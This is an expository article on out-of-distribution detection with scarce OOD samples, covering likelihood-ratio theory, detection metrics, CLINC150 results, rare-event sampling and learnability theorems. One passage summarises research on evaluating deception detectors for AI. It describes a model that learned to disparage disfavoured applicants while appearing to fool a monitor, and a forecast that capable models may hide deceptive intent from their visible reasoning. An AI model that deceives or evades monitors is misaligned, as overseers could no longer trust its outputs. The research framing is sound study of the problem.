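# Estimating out-of-distribution data when representative samples are scarce

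## What out-of-distribution means and why its distribution matters

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs that come from a different probability distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Models tend to perform well on inputs that resemble their training data and worse on others, often with no drop in confidence to warn the user. OOD detection identifies OOD inputs as they arrive, so that a system can refuse them or pass them to a person. This requires some idea of what OOD inputs look like, but developers seldom have a representative sample of them.

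*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical case, a dialogue system for personal finance. Its developers write a fixed list of intents (things a user may want, such as checking a balance), gather example phrasings of each, and train a classifier to match every request to one intent. Users do not know the list, so eventually somebody asks for something that is not on it. Because the classifier can only output listed intents, it picks one anyway, and the user gets an unrelated answer. A better system would reply that it does not support the request.

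Larson and colleagues tested how often systems recognise requests they don't support, using a dataset of 150 intents and 1,200 requests that fit none of them. The unsupported requests include asking how the user's sports teams are doing and asking for the extended zip code of an address. They are short and ordinary, and similar in style to the supported requests. The best classifier they tested, a version of the language model BERT, matched about 96% or more of supported requests to the right intent. No system recognised more than 66% of the unsupported ones, even with 250 examples of such requests in training. These systems date from 2019, but the results show that a system can classify familiar inputs well and still miss many unfamiliar ones.

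### Which differences count

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution that produced the training set. Surveys write this distribution as P(X,Y), a joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y. For the assistant, X is the text of a request and Y is the intent behind it. Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes data from any other distribution. That definition is broad, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that interpretations of the term still vary.

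*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of change. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same, as when a customer asks for a balance in dialect or through a bad speech recogniser. Under semantic shift, new classes or meanings appear, as with the question about sports teams. New classes bring new inputs, so semantic shift also changes the distribution of X.

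Most detection research targets semantic shift, where an input belongs to a new class, because every label the model can choose is then wrong. If only the style of a request has changed, one of the labels is still correct, and the developer would rather have the model find it. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical image classification, where a cautious hospital may want a model to reject anything that departs from its training data. They define OOD detection more broadly as detecting inputs to which a model cannot or should not generalise.

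A distribution's support is the region of inputs in which it can produce data. The ID and OOD supports often overlap, so an OOD input can lie inside the ID support. If they did not overlap, a perfect detector would exist in principle. For example, a customer who types "what is my balance" may mean a current account, which the assistant handles, or a gift card, which it does not. The text is identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the text can always identify which distribution the request came from.

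### Detection as a comparison

In use, then, inputs arrive from two sources with no mark to tell them apart. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, model the stream as a mixture. With π for the OOD share, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, the distribution met in use is

P_test = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out.

A detector has to guess, from x alone, which component produced it. The density p_in(x) indicates how readily the ID source produces inputs like x, but that settles nothing by itself. An input can be rare among ID data and still rarer among OOD data, in which case it is probably ID. It can also be common among ID data and far more common among OOD data. What matters is the likelihood ratio

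r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x).

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give two arguments for this ratio. The first rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. Among all rules that wrongly flag at most a given share of ID inputs, the rule that flags x whenever r(x) exceeds a threshold catches the most OOD inputs.

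We can see why if we fix the share of ID data we are willing to flag by mistake. Flagging a small region of inputs wrongly flags ID data in proportion to p_in there and catches OOD data in proportion to p_out. We therefore catch the most OOD data by flagging the region with the highest ratio p_out/p_in, then the next highest, until we reach the tolerated share. This holds for any tolerated share, so no other score can catch more OOD data while wrongly flagging the same share of ID data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also makes this point.

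The second argument uses Bayes' rule. Given the mixture, the posterior probability that x is OOD is

P(OOD | x) = π p_out(x) / [π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x)] = 1 / [1 + (1 − π) / (π r(x))].

This probability rises with r(x), so ranking inputs by the posterior or by the ratio gives the same order. The OOD share doesn't change that order, but it does change the threshold for flagging an input. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to flag x when the posterior exceeds one half, which happens when r(x) is greater than (1 − π)/π.

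Given samples from both distributions, a developer could treat this as ordinary two-class classification. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal classifier trained to tell ID from OOD samples outputs exactly this posterior, with π set by the proportions of each in training, so the developer doesn't have to estimate either density separately. The training set is a sample from P_in, and developers can use it to estimate p_in with varying success, but they usually have no such sample from P_out. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a paper on finding unknown objects in images, explains that this is because p_out would have to represent every possible class outside the training set.

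The notation P_out makes the problem look slightly simpler than it is, because it suggests a single distribution. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), a study of image classifiers for marine monitoring, treats the alternative to the ID distribution as a family of distributions, any of which might produce the next foreign input. The lemma guarantees a best test against each member of the family, but not a single test that is best against all of them.

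### The same input under two alternatives

A one-dimensional example adapted from Zhang and Wischik shows how much depends on the missing OOD distribution. Suppose the ID data follow the standard normal distribution, N(0,1), and the input is x = 0.05. The ID density at x is about 0.398, which is near its maximum.

Suppose first that OOD data follow N(4,1). Their density at 0.05 is about 0.00016. The ratio of OOD to ID density simplifies to exp(4x − 8), which at this input is exp(−7.8), or about 0.0004. The input is about 2,400 times more probable under the ID distribution, so a detector should accept it.

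Now suppose that OOD data follow N(0, 0.1²), a tight cluster around zero. At x = 0.05, their density is about 3.52, and the ratio of OOD to ID density, 10 exp(−49.5x²), is about 8.8. The detector should now flag this input, although neither the input nor the ID distribution has changed. A rule that flags only inputs with low ID density would miss it.

Rejecting the input under the tight cluster makes sense only if OOD inputs are reasonably common. With π at one half, the posterior probability that x is OOD is about 90% for the tight cluster and 0.04% for the distant one. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, the posterior for the tight cluster falls to about 8%, and a developer who weighs both errors equally should accept the input. The decision changes at an OOD share of roughly 10%. It therefore depends on two unknowns, the shape of the OOD distribution and its share of the traffic, although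 a developer who fixes the tolerated rate of false alarms can set a threshold without knowing the share.

### Scores and error rates

Practical detectors give each input x an OOD score, a proxy for r(x), and compare it with a threshold. If higher scores indicate OOD inputs, the detector accepts x as ID when its score is below the threshold and flags it as OOD when its score is above. Many papers reverse the sign. Researchers commonly treat ID as the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of ID inputs accepted and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted.

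AUROC is the area under the curve that these two rates trace as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random ID input and a random OOD input in the right order, with ties counting as one half. Chance performance gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

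In the Gaussian example both measures follow exactly from the normal distribution. A developer who guesses one alternative and uses its likelihood ratio as the score would obtain these results:

| OOD distribution assumed | OOD distribution met in use | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) | N(4,1) | 99.8% | 0.9% |
| N(4,1) | N(0, 0.1²) | 50% | about 100% |
| N(0, 0.1²) | N(0, 0.1²) | 93.7% | 53% |
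| N(0, 0.1²) | N(4,1) | 0.5% | about 100% |

If the guess about the OOD distribution is right, the score is the best possible one for that pair of distributions, but a wrong guess can make it no better than chance or make it rank nearly every pair of in-distribution and OOD inputs backwards. For the tight cluster, more than half of the OOD inputs pass at the usual threshold even though the AUROC is 93.7%. No other score would do better, because the overlap between the distributions sets the limit.

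The false positive rate also depends on which class is treated as positive, and *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* reports significantly different rates for the two choices. If OOD were the positive class in the tight-cluster case, FPR95 would be the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged by a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs, and it would be 16% instead of 53%. AUROC would stay the same. Comparing FPR95 between two papers therefore requires checking which class each paper treats as positive.

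### Early statements of the problem

The difficulty predates the term "OOD detection". Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993) describes it in a fault monitor he was building for the large antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. His classifier covered the normal state and three common faults. Thousands of other faults were possible, and although each was very unlikely, at least one was likely to occur over time.

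Smyth added an extra state for everything else and computed its probability by Bayes' rule. He fitted the density of sensor readings under the known states to data and left the frequency of unknown states to the designer's judgement. The calculation also needed the density of readings under the unknown state. He called choosing such a density "basically ill-posed" and in practice assumed a flat one over a bounded range of values.

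The monitor was still useful. In one test on an antenna in California, it assigned a stretch of readings to the unknown state when no fault was supposed to be present. A later inspection found large disturbances of unknown origin in the sensor record, so this was not the false alarm it had seemed to be. A model without the extra state also reacted at that moment, but it labelled the disturbance as one of the known faults, much as the finance assistant assigns a strange request to one of its listed intents.

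Smyth thought the main weakness of his method was having to specify a density for the unknown state. Setting a threshold on the density of the known data would avoid this, but he pointed out that choosing the threshold directly is itself a problem, and that assuming a density for the unknown state can be seen as a way of choosing it. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this connection precise by showing that ranking inputs by ID density alone is optimal if the OOD data are uniform.

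In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) asked whether industry could trust a neural network in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on the problem of monitoring oil flow in pipelines. According to Zhang and Wischik, Bishop treated deciding whether an input is novel as a choice between two distributions and suggested a constant for the unknown one, much as Smyth had done.

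Three decades later, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) still lists the lack of representative OOD data as a major challenge, because estimating the OOD distribution depends on such data. The survey sorts detection methods by how much OOD data each one assumes. Text outside the assistant's list of intents is easy to find, since almost any encyclopaedia page will do. A representative sample is harder to get because it would have to consist of the unsupported requests that the assistant's customers will make, in the proportions in which they will make them.

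## Why representative samples are hard to collect

### No list to sample from

Survey researchers prefer to draw a random sample from a list of the whole population, such as a register of voters, so that every member has a chance of selection. Nobody can write such a list for OOD inputs, because developers define them only as inputs that fall outside a given distribution. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) describes the same difficulty for images in general, citing 10^400 as a very conservative lower bound on the number of different pictures a camera could take at 1200 by 1200 pixels. Nobody can list all of these and pick at random, so dataset builders name some categories and fill each with the images they can find. Statisticians call this quota sampling.

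The images that are easiest to find, such as the top results of a web search, may not be typical of their category. Goldman and Tsotsos also list "negative set bias", a shortage of examples of what a category is not, such as objects other than boats in pictures taken at sea. OOD data consists entirely of such negatives.

Some of the unsupported requests in CLINC150, the dataset Larson and colleagues built, were mistakes by crowd workers who tried to write a request for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that matched none of them. For the rest, the team gave workers prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and took at most four requests from each prompt to keep the collection varied. Different prompts would have produced different requests, and the workers, who were paid 20 cents a task, were only imagining a conversation with an assistant.

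Even so, these unsupported requests were hard to recognise. When the team added 100 of them to the training data as a 151st intent, BERT recognised only 40.3% of those held back for testing, far below its accuracy on supported requests. FastText, a much simpler neural network, recognised 9.7%. BERT recognised 52.3% when the team instead trained it only on supported requests and flagged any request on which its confidence was low.

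The team's requests have stayed in use longer than the classifiers. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a paper on sorting texts into categories, uses 1,000 of them as its standard for texts that belong in no category. A method that does well on this standard has learned to recognise what the 2019 prompts happened to elicit, which may not resemble what users of another system will ask.

### Waiting for rare inputs

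A developer could avoid the collector's choices by recording real traffic and waiting for OOD inputs to turn up. Suppose that a fraction p of inputs are of the kind the developer wants, and that inputs arrive independently. The probability that n inputs include none of them is (1 − p)^n. To see at least one with 95% probability, the developer needs this to equal 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

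because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If one input in 100,000 is of the right kind, the developer needs about 300,000 inputs. An assistant that receives 1,000 requests a day would take ten months to supply them.

One example is also too few to estimate a distribution. If the rare inputs come in 100 equally common kinds, each kind has a rate of one in ten million, and the wait for a particular kind grows to 30 million inputs, or about 82 years at the same traffic.

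*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses this formula to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the rate to within 20%, rather than only put an upper bound on it, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

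Ten years later, one company has nearly covered the first distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. A local news article, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a fatal crash during those miles, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another vehicle hit him. The company still has too few miles to give separate statistics for fatal crashes, according to Clubic's French news report *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

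The RAND calculation also assumes that the cars and how people use them stay the same throughout, as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list. Waymo recently opened a service in Las Vegas, and miles driven in Phoenix are evidence about Las Vegas only to the extent that the two cities present similar situations.

Fatal crashes are distinct from OOD inputs, but the same arithmetic of rare events applies to both, and an unfamiliar object on the road can lead to a crash. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity is the main obstacle to making autonomous vehicles safe with deep learning. They report that common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one in the data these vehicles use to perceive their surroundings, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios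 below a thousand to one. A single misclassified video frame may do no harm, but a run of them can be dangerous, and such runs are even rarer. As safety improves, the remaining dangerous events become harder to observe.

Liu and Feng add a mathematical argument that rare examples are hard to learn from even when the training data include them. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps, and it estimates each step by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose that examples of ordinary driving push the parameters about as hard as rare examples do, but that their pushes cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then add only noise to the estimate. If the developer could set their contribution to zero, the variance of the estimate would fall by a factor of at least 1/p, where p is the fraction of examples that are rare. For events that make up one example in a million,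 that is a factor of at least a million.

The assumption about equally hard pushes is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are still random, so the factor of a million may not hold throughout training. The remedy is also circular, as Liu and Feng partly acknowledge, because a developer must define and find the rare events before training on them alone.

### The cost of labels

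Recorded traffic arrives without labels, so somebody has to read it. Larson and colleagues found this laborious even when they had asked for the inputs they wanted. Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote in response to the special prompts were unsupported, and checking them took expert knowledge of the supported intents. To confirm that a request is unsupported, a reader has to rule out all 150 intents, whereas finding one that fits is enough to confirm that it is supported.

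Lang and colleagues therefore consider it more realistic to assume that a developer has a few labelled OOD examples than a large supply. When OOD inputs are rare, finding even a few can take a lot of work. We would expect three OOD inputs among the 300,000 in the earlier calculation. A reader who wrongly marks one ordinary input in a thousand as OOD would add about 300 false ones. Rereading the marked inputs would remove most of these errors with little extra work, but the developer would still have needed 300,000 readings to get three examples.

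Having people read only the inputs that an existing detector flags as possibly OOD reduces the amount of reading, but it reintroduces selection bias. The sample leaves out every OOD input that the detector classifies as in-distribution with high confidence, and these are the inputs the developer most needs to know about.

### Inputs that do not exist yet

Some OOD inputs are missing because nobody has produced them yet. Lang and colleagues note that a large language model's training text stops at a certain date, while people keep inventing new tasks. If a bank launches a product next year, customers will ask the bank's assistant about it, but the bank can't collect those requests today, however much it spends.

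Even the best samples can become unrepresentative over time. Goldman and Tsotsos suggest that a hospital could keep every X-ray it takes in a year and treat the collection as a random sample of its images. Nobody would then choose which images to include, but the sample would be representative only if X-rays change little from year to year, and only of that hospital's images.

The source of the inputs may also react to the detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider this possibility for AI systems that deceive people in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Several research groups have built detectors for this behaviour, some of which look at a model's internal workings. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently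 label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of them.

Representative samples of deception are scarce because they are hard to label. Language models readily produce false statements, but researchers cannot easily tell which ones are meant to deceive. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording without any plan. The summaries look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to test the model in many altered situations before labelling the summaries.

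Role-play causes a second ambiguity, because a model that lies in character may not be deceiving anyone, just as an author who writes a lying character is not deceiving the reader. One prompt from MASK, a dataset for measuring honesty in models, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it surrounded the lie with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models how plausible various prompts were, all but one rated most groups of MASK prompts far below prompts from real users.

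Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to claim this under questioning and was hard to persuade otherwise. They think it is more accurate to say that the prompt changed the model's belief about itself than that the model was lying.

Good performance on role-play therefore shows that a detector works on one distribution, but its developers want to use it on another. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases may still generalise to complex ones, as has often happened in machine learning, but checking this would require the examples that are missing.

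Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and when it contains an explicit intention to deceive, the example is usually easy to label. Smith and colleagues regard this as a useful source of examples for current models, but warn that more capable models may avoid detection by keeping such intentions out of the text. Researchers would then have labelled examples only of the deception that is easiest to catch. This is a forecast, and the wider argument is based on only a few case studies, mostly of Google's own models, but deception is difficult to label whether or not the forecast is correct.

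### More data from the wrong source

These causes can leave a developer with too few examples, or with many examples of the wrong kind. Collecting more examples helps only with the first problem, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose 80% of the unsupported requests an assistant will meet concern finance, and its detector catches half of these finance requests. The remaining 20% concern unrelated subjects, and the detector catches 95% of those. Its true recall is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%. The developer doesn't know this and tests the detector on requests from a public source, where the proportions are reversed. The expected measured recall is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95% = 86%.

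The estimate's error comes from variance and bias. The variance comes from random sampling and shrinks as the sample grows. The bias is the 27-percentage-point gap between the two sources, and it stays the same at any sample size. The last column below combines them as the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

| Source of the test requests | Number | Expected recall | 95% margin from sampling | Typical error |
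|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public source | 100 | 86% | ±6.8 points | 27.2 points |
| Public source | 10,000 | 86% | ±0.7 points | 27.0 points |
| Public source | 1,000,000 | 86% | ±0.07 points | 27.0 points |
| The assistant's own traffic | 100 | 59% | ±9.6 points | 4.9 points |

If the developer collects a million public requests instead of 100, the typical error barely changes but the margin of error shrinks to almost zero, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong number. Four requests drawn at random from the unsupported part of the real traffic would give a typical error of about 25 points, slightly lower than the error from a million public requests.

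A developer who knew the true proportions could correct the public sample by measuring recall separately for each kind of request and weighting the results 80 to 20. Goldman and Tsotsos write that reliable quota samples require, among other things, the size of each group from a trustworthy outside source. Such a source rarely exists for OOD data, and weighting cannot make up for kinds of request that are missing from the sample.

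An experiment by Larson and colleagues bears on the same question in training. They built a two-stage system that first decides whether a request is supported and, if it is, assigns an intent. For the first stage, they had 250 unsupported requests and 15,000 supported ones. To reduce the imbalance, they either cut the supported requests to 1,000 or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the unsupported side. The table gives the share of unsupported requests that each classifier recognised.

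| Classifier | Fewer supported requests | Wikipedia sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 22.7% | 31.4% |
| SVM | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| CNN | 25.6% | 39.7% |
| MLP | 52.8% | 32.4% |
| BERT | 46.5% | 40.4% |

Adding Wikipedia text helped the three weaker classifiers but the two strongest got worse, though Larson and colleagues concluded that it appears to help. The comparison is confounded because the number of supported requests changed along with the source of the unsupported ones. Still, BERT recognised 59.2% of unsupported requests when the team trained it on the same 250 unsupported requests as a 151st intent, without Wikipedia text. Wikipedia sentences look little like what people say to an assistant, so a capable classifier may learn to separate the two styles without learning which requests are unsupported.

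Raw OOD data, such as encyclopaedia text, are among the easiest data to obtain, and only relevant OOD data are scarce. Much research relies on this distinction. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that several fields came up with the idea of training on outliers borrowed from other datasets, each giving it a different name and treating it as new. If borrowed data can be made relevant enough, by careful selection or by training methods that generalise from them, the shortage matters less than the rarity of OOD events suggests.

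Out-of-distribution text and photographs are relatively easy to collect because the internet supplies both in bulk. Samples are much harder to collect when they must come from a particular process. Salehi and colleagues observe that defects are rare in industrial inspection, and a factory looking for cracked parts gains little from large numbers of unrelated photographs. Similarly, Smyth's antennas could produce readings for a new fault only if one of them developed that fault.

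## What can be learned from in-distribution data alone

A developer who cannot sample the out-of-distribution (OOD) distribution usually has plenty of in-distribution (ID) data. Learning theory offers a way to study what can be learned from those data. In its standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will with high probability find a rule nearly as good as the best one available. In ordinary classification, the training and test inputs come from the same distribution, but in OOD detection the algorithm trains only on ID data and is tested on a mixture of ID and OOD data.

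*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this framework to OOD detection, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) used a looser definition of learning and reached less pessimistic results.

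### Domains, risk and learnability

A domain is a pair D = (P_in, P_out) of an ID and an OOD distribution. A domain space is the set of all domains the developer considers possible. The algorithm can use knowledge of this set, for example that OOD inputs are always at least a certain distance from ID inputs, but it has no direct information about which domain is the true one.

A rule h accepts or flags each input, and it can make two kinds of error:

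R_in(h) = the probability that h flags an input drawn from P_in

R_out(h) = the probability that h accepts an input drawn from P_out

The risk of the rule is the average of the two, weighted by the OOD share:

R_D(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h).

Let H be the set of rules the algorithm can choose from, S a training sample of n ID inputs, and A(S) the rule that algorithm A picks after seeing S. OOD detection is learnable in a domain space if some algorithm satisfies

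E[R_D(A(S))] − inf R_D(h) ≤ ε(n) for every domain D in the space,

where the infimum runs over the rules in H and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The left-hand side is the excess risk, so the algorithm pays only for errors that a better choice of rule would have avoided. The difficulty comes from the words "for every domain", because one algorithm has to succeed whichever pair turns out to be true. Fang and colleagues also require it to sort accepted inputs into the right classes, which the examples below leave out.

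### Two domains with the same training data

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose the only possible inputs are a, b and c, ID inputs are a or b with equal probability, and 60% of the inputs in use are OOD. The developer considers two domains possible. Every OOD input is c in domain 1 and b in domain 2.

Any sensible rule accepts a and flags c, so the only choice is whether to accept or flag b. ID inputs equal to b make up 20% of all traffic. In domain 1, flagging b therefore adds 0.2 to the risk. In domain 2, OOD inputs equal to b make up another 60% of traffic, so accepting b gives a risk of 0.6 and flagging it gives a risk of 0.2.

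| Rule | Risk in domain 1 | Excess | Risk in domain 2 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept b | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Flag b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The training data are a random string of a's and b's in both domains, so no algorithm can tell the domains apart, however long the string. If an algorithm hedges by accepting b with probability q, its expected excess risk is 0.2(1 − q) in domain 1 and 0.4q in domain 2. Both are about 0.13 at q = 1/3, and any other value of q makes one of them worse. The excess risk therefore cannot shrink to zero in both domains, even though the algorithm knows π and has only two candidates for the OOD distribution.

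*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee performance above random chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. Informally, if all OOD data consisted of the one input that any given detector scores as most clearly ID, no ID input could score better, so the detector's AUROC would be at most 50%. Such an OOD distribution may be far-fetched, but ruling it out requires an assumption about P_out that does not come from the training data.

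### When the supports overlap

Domain 2 is also difficult because its ID and OOD supports overlap at b, a problem central to Fang and colleagues' theory. The best decision at b therefore depends on the OOD share, π, as it did for the tight cluster in the Gaussian example. The best rule accepts b when π is below one third and flags it when π is above that, but ID data contain no information about π.

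Fang and colleagues express this as a "linear condition". For every OOD share, the lowest achievable risk must equal the weighted sum of the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error, each found separately:

inf R_D(h) = (1 − π) inf R_in(h) + π inf R_out(h).

The condition holds when the rules can do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once. It fails in domain 2 at π = 0.6. A rule that accepts a and b has no ID error, and a rule that flags b has no OOD error, so the right-hand side is zero, but the lowest achievable risk is 0.2. When only one domain is possible and π is unknown, OOD detection is learnable exactly when the condition holds.

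If every pair of distributions is possible, some pairs overlap in this way, and Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is then not learnable with any set of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. It is also not learnable in this general case when performance is measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on π, if the algorithm can choose between two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

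### When the supports are disjoint

Ruling out overlap ensures that a perfect rule exists in every domain, but the algorithm still has to find it. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, the ID distribution is uniform over all but one of them, and every OOD input is the missing one. The algorithm is given all this except which input is missing.

After 1,000 training examples, at least 999,000 inputs remain unseen, and nothing in the sample shows which of them is the missing input. If the algorithm accepts a fraction q of the unseen inputs, then averaged over the possible positions of the missing input, its OOD error is q and its ID error is at least about 0.999(1 − q). With equal shares of ID and OOD traffic, the risk is about 50% for any q, which is no better than random guessing.

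More data solves this version of the problem because the number of inputs is finite, so an algorithm can memorise the ID ones. If it accepts only inputs it has already seen, it never accepts an OOD input. It would wrongly flag about 5% of ID inputs after three million examples and almost none after ten million.

ID data alone is no longer enough when inputs can take any value in an interval. Garov and Chaudhuri consider ID data spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for a gap, with all OOD data at a point inside the gap. For any number of samples, the gap can be too narrow for them to reveal. They prove that no algorithm can keep its expected risk below π(1 − π) in every domain where ID and OOD data have disjoint supports. This bound is 25% when half the traffic is OOD. Averaging over the position of the gap, as in the example of a million inputs, raises the bound to the smaller of π and 1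 − π, which a developer can match without any data by accepting or flagging every input.

Fang and colleagues had already proved a narrower result using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but not OOD detection with disjoint supports. They showed that learning fails in that setting if the VC dimension is finite, every input is flagged by at least one rule, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

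They nevertheless conjectured that learning would succeed if each domain also had a rule that came close to both the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a set of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Because each rule rejects only one number, the set has a VC dimension of 1 and would be easy to learn from labelled ID and OOD examples. With ID examples alone, the hidden gap is a problem again.

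### Conditions under which learning succeeds

Fang and colleagues found several sets of conditions under which OOD detection is learnable. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, and there is one ID class, learning succeeds when the algorithm can choose from essentially every possible rule. It needs that many rules because the ID data could occupy any subset of the inputs.

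Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for fully connected neural networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. For disjoint supports, some network architecture makes OOD detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, larger architectures of the same kind also work. The theorem also covers three common ways of turning a network's outputs into an OOD score, and they regard it as theoretical support for those methods.

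The theorem offers limited practical support. Digital images meet its condition because there are finitely many of them, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7398 different images. If an algorithm can succeed only by seeing most of the inputs, the guarantee begins at sample sizes that nobody will ever reach. The theorem establishes that the error eventually goes to zero, but the algorithm may still make no progress on a real dataset.

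A more useful condition, which Fang and colleagues call compatibility, is that each ID distribution has a single rule that is nearly optimal for every OOD distribution that might accompany it. If only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs lie in a bounded region, learning succeeds exactly when this condition holds. The example with inputs a, b and c violates it, because the same ID distribution can occur with either of two OOD distributions that require opposite decisions about b.

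They also obtain a positive result when the density of the data is bounded above and below. Suppose an equal mixture of ID and OOD data has a density between 1/b and b everywhere in a known region of finite volume, where b is now a constant. OOD detection is then learnable if some available rule makes no errors and the set of rules is not too complex.

With these density limits, a low ID error guarantees a low OOD error. Suppose the algorithm chooses a rule that accepts nearly all the ID data and no more volume than the true ID region. Because the density is at least 1/b, a rule that misses little ID data also misses little of the true ID region's volume. It can then accept at most that much volume outside the region, and because the density is at most b, little OOD data can fit there. The OOD error is therefore at most b² times the ID error. If b = 2 and the rule flags 1% of ID inputs by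 mistake, it accepts at most 4% of OOD inputs.

This argument assumes that the OOD data fill all the space the ID data leave empty. The assumption resembles Smyth's flat background density for unknown antenna faults, but it allows the density to vary somewhat. It also rules out the case in which the earlier algorithms failed, where OOD inputs cluster tightly in a hidden gap.

### One sample size, or enough samples eventually

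The definition of learnability used so far requires one error bound for all domains, so one sample size must suffice for all of them. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. In their non-uniform version, the algorithm can keep drawing ID samples until it has enough, and that number can depend on the domain. The algorithm must still stop eventually and, with high probability, return a good rule.

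Memorising shows how an algorithm can use ID data to decide when to stop, even when no sample size fixed in advance is always enough. Suppose the number of possible inputs is finite but unknown. An algorithm can memorise its training examples, test itself on fresh ID samples, and stop when few of them are new. This works for a million inputs or a billion, but any fixed sample size would be too small for some number of inputs. The stopping rule works because the algorithm's OOD error is zero from the start, and ID data are enough to measure the remaining error.

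Garov and Chaudhuri turn this idea into a general procedure. Given a sample, it considers every domain that could have produced it and accepts only the inputs that lie outside the OOD support in all of those domains. The procedure never accepts an OOD input if the true domain is among those considered, but it may flag many ID inputs. Whether that ID error shrinks depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions about the domain | Learnable with enough samples for each domain? | Learnable with one sample size for all domains? |
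|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Yes if the ID support has a known size limit, otherwise not in general |
| Disjoint supports, smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes if the ID support has a known size limit, otherwise not in general |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a size limit |

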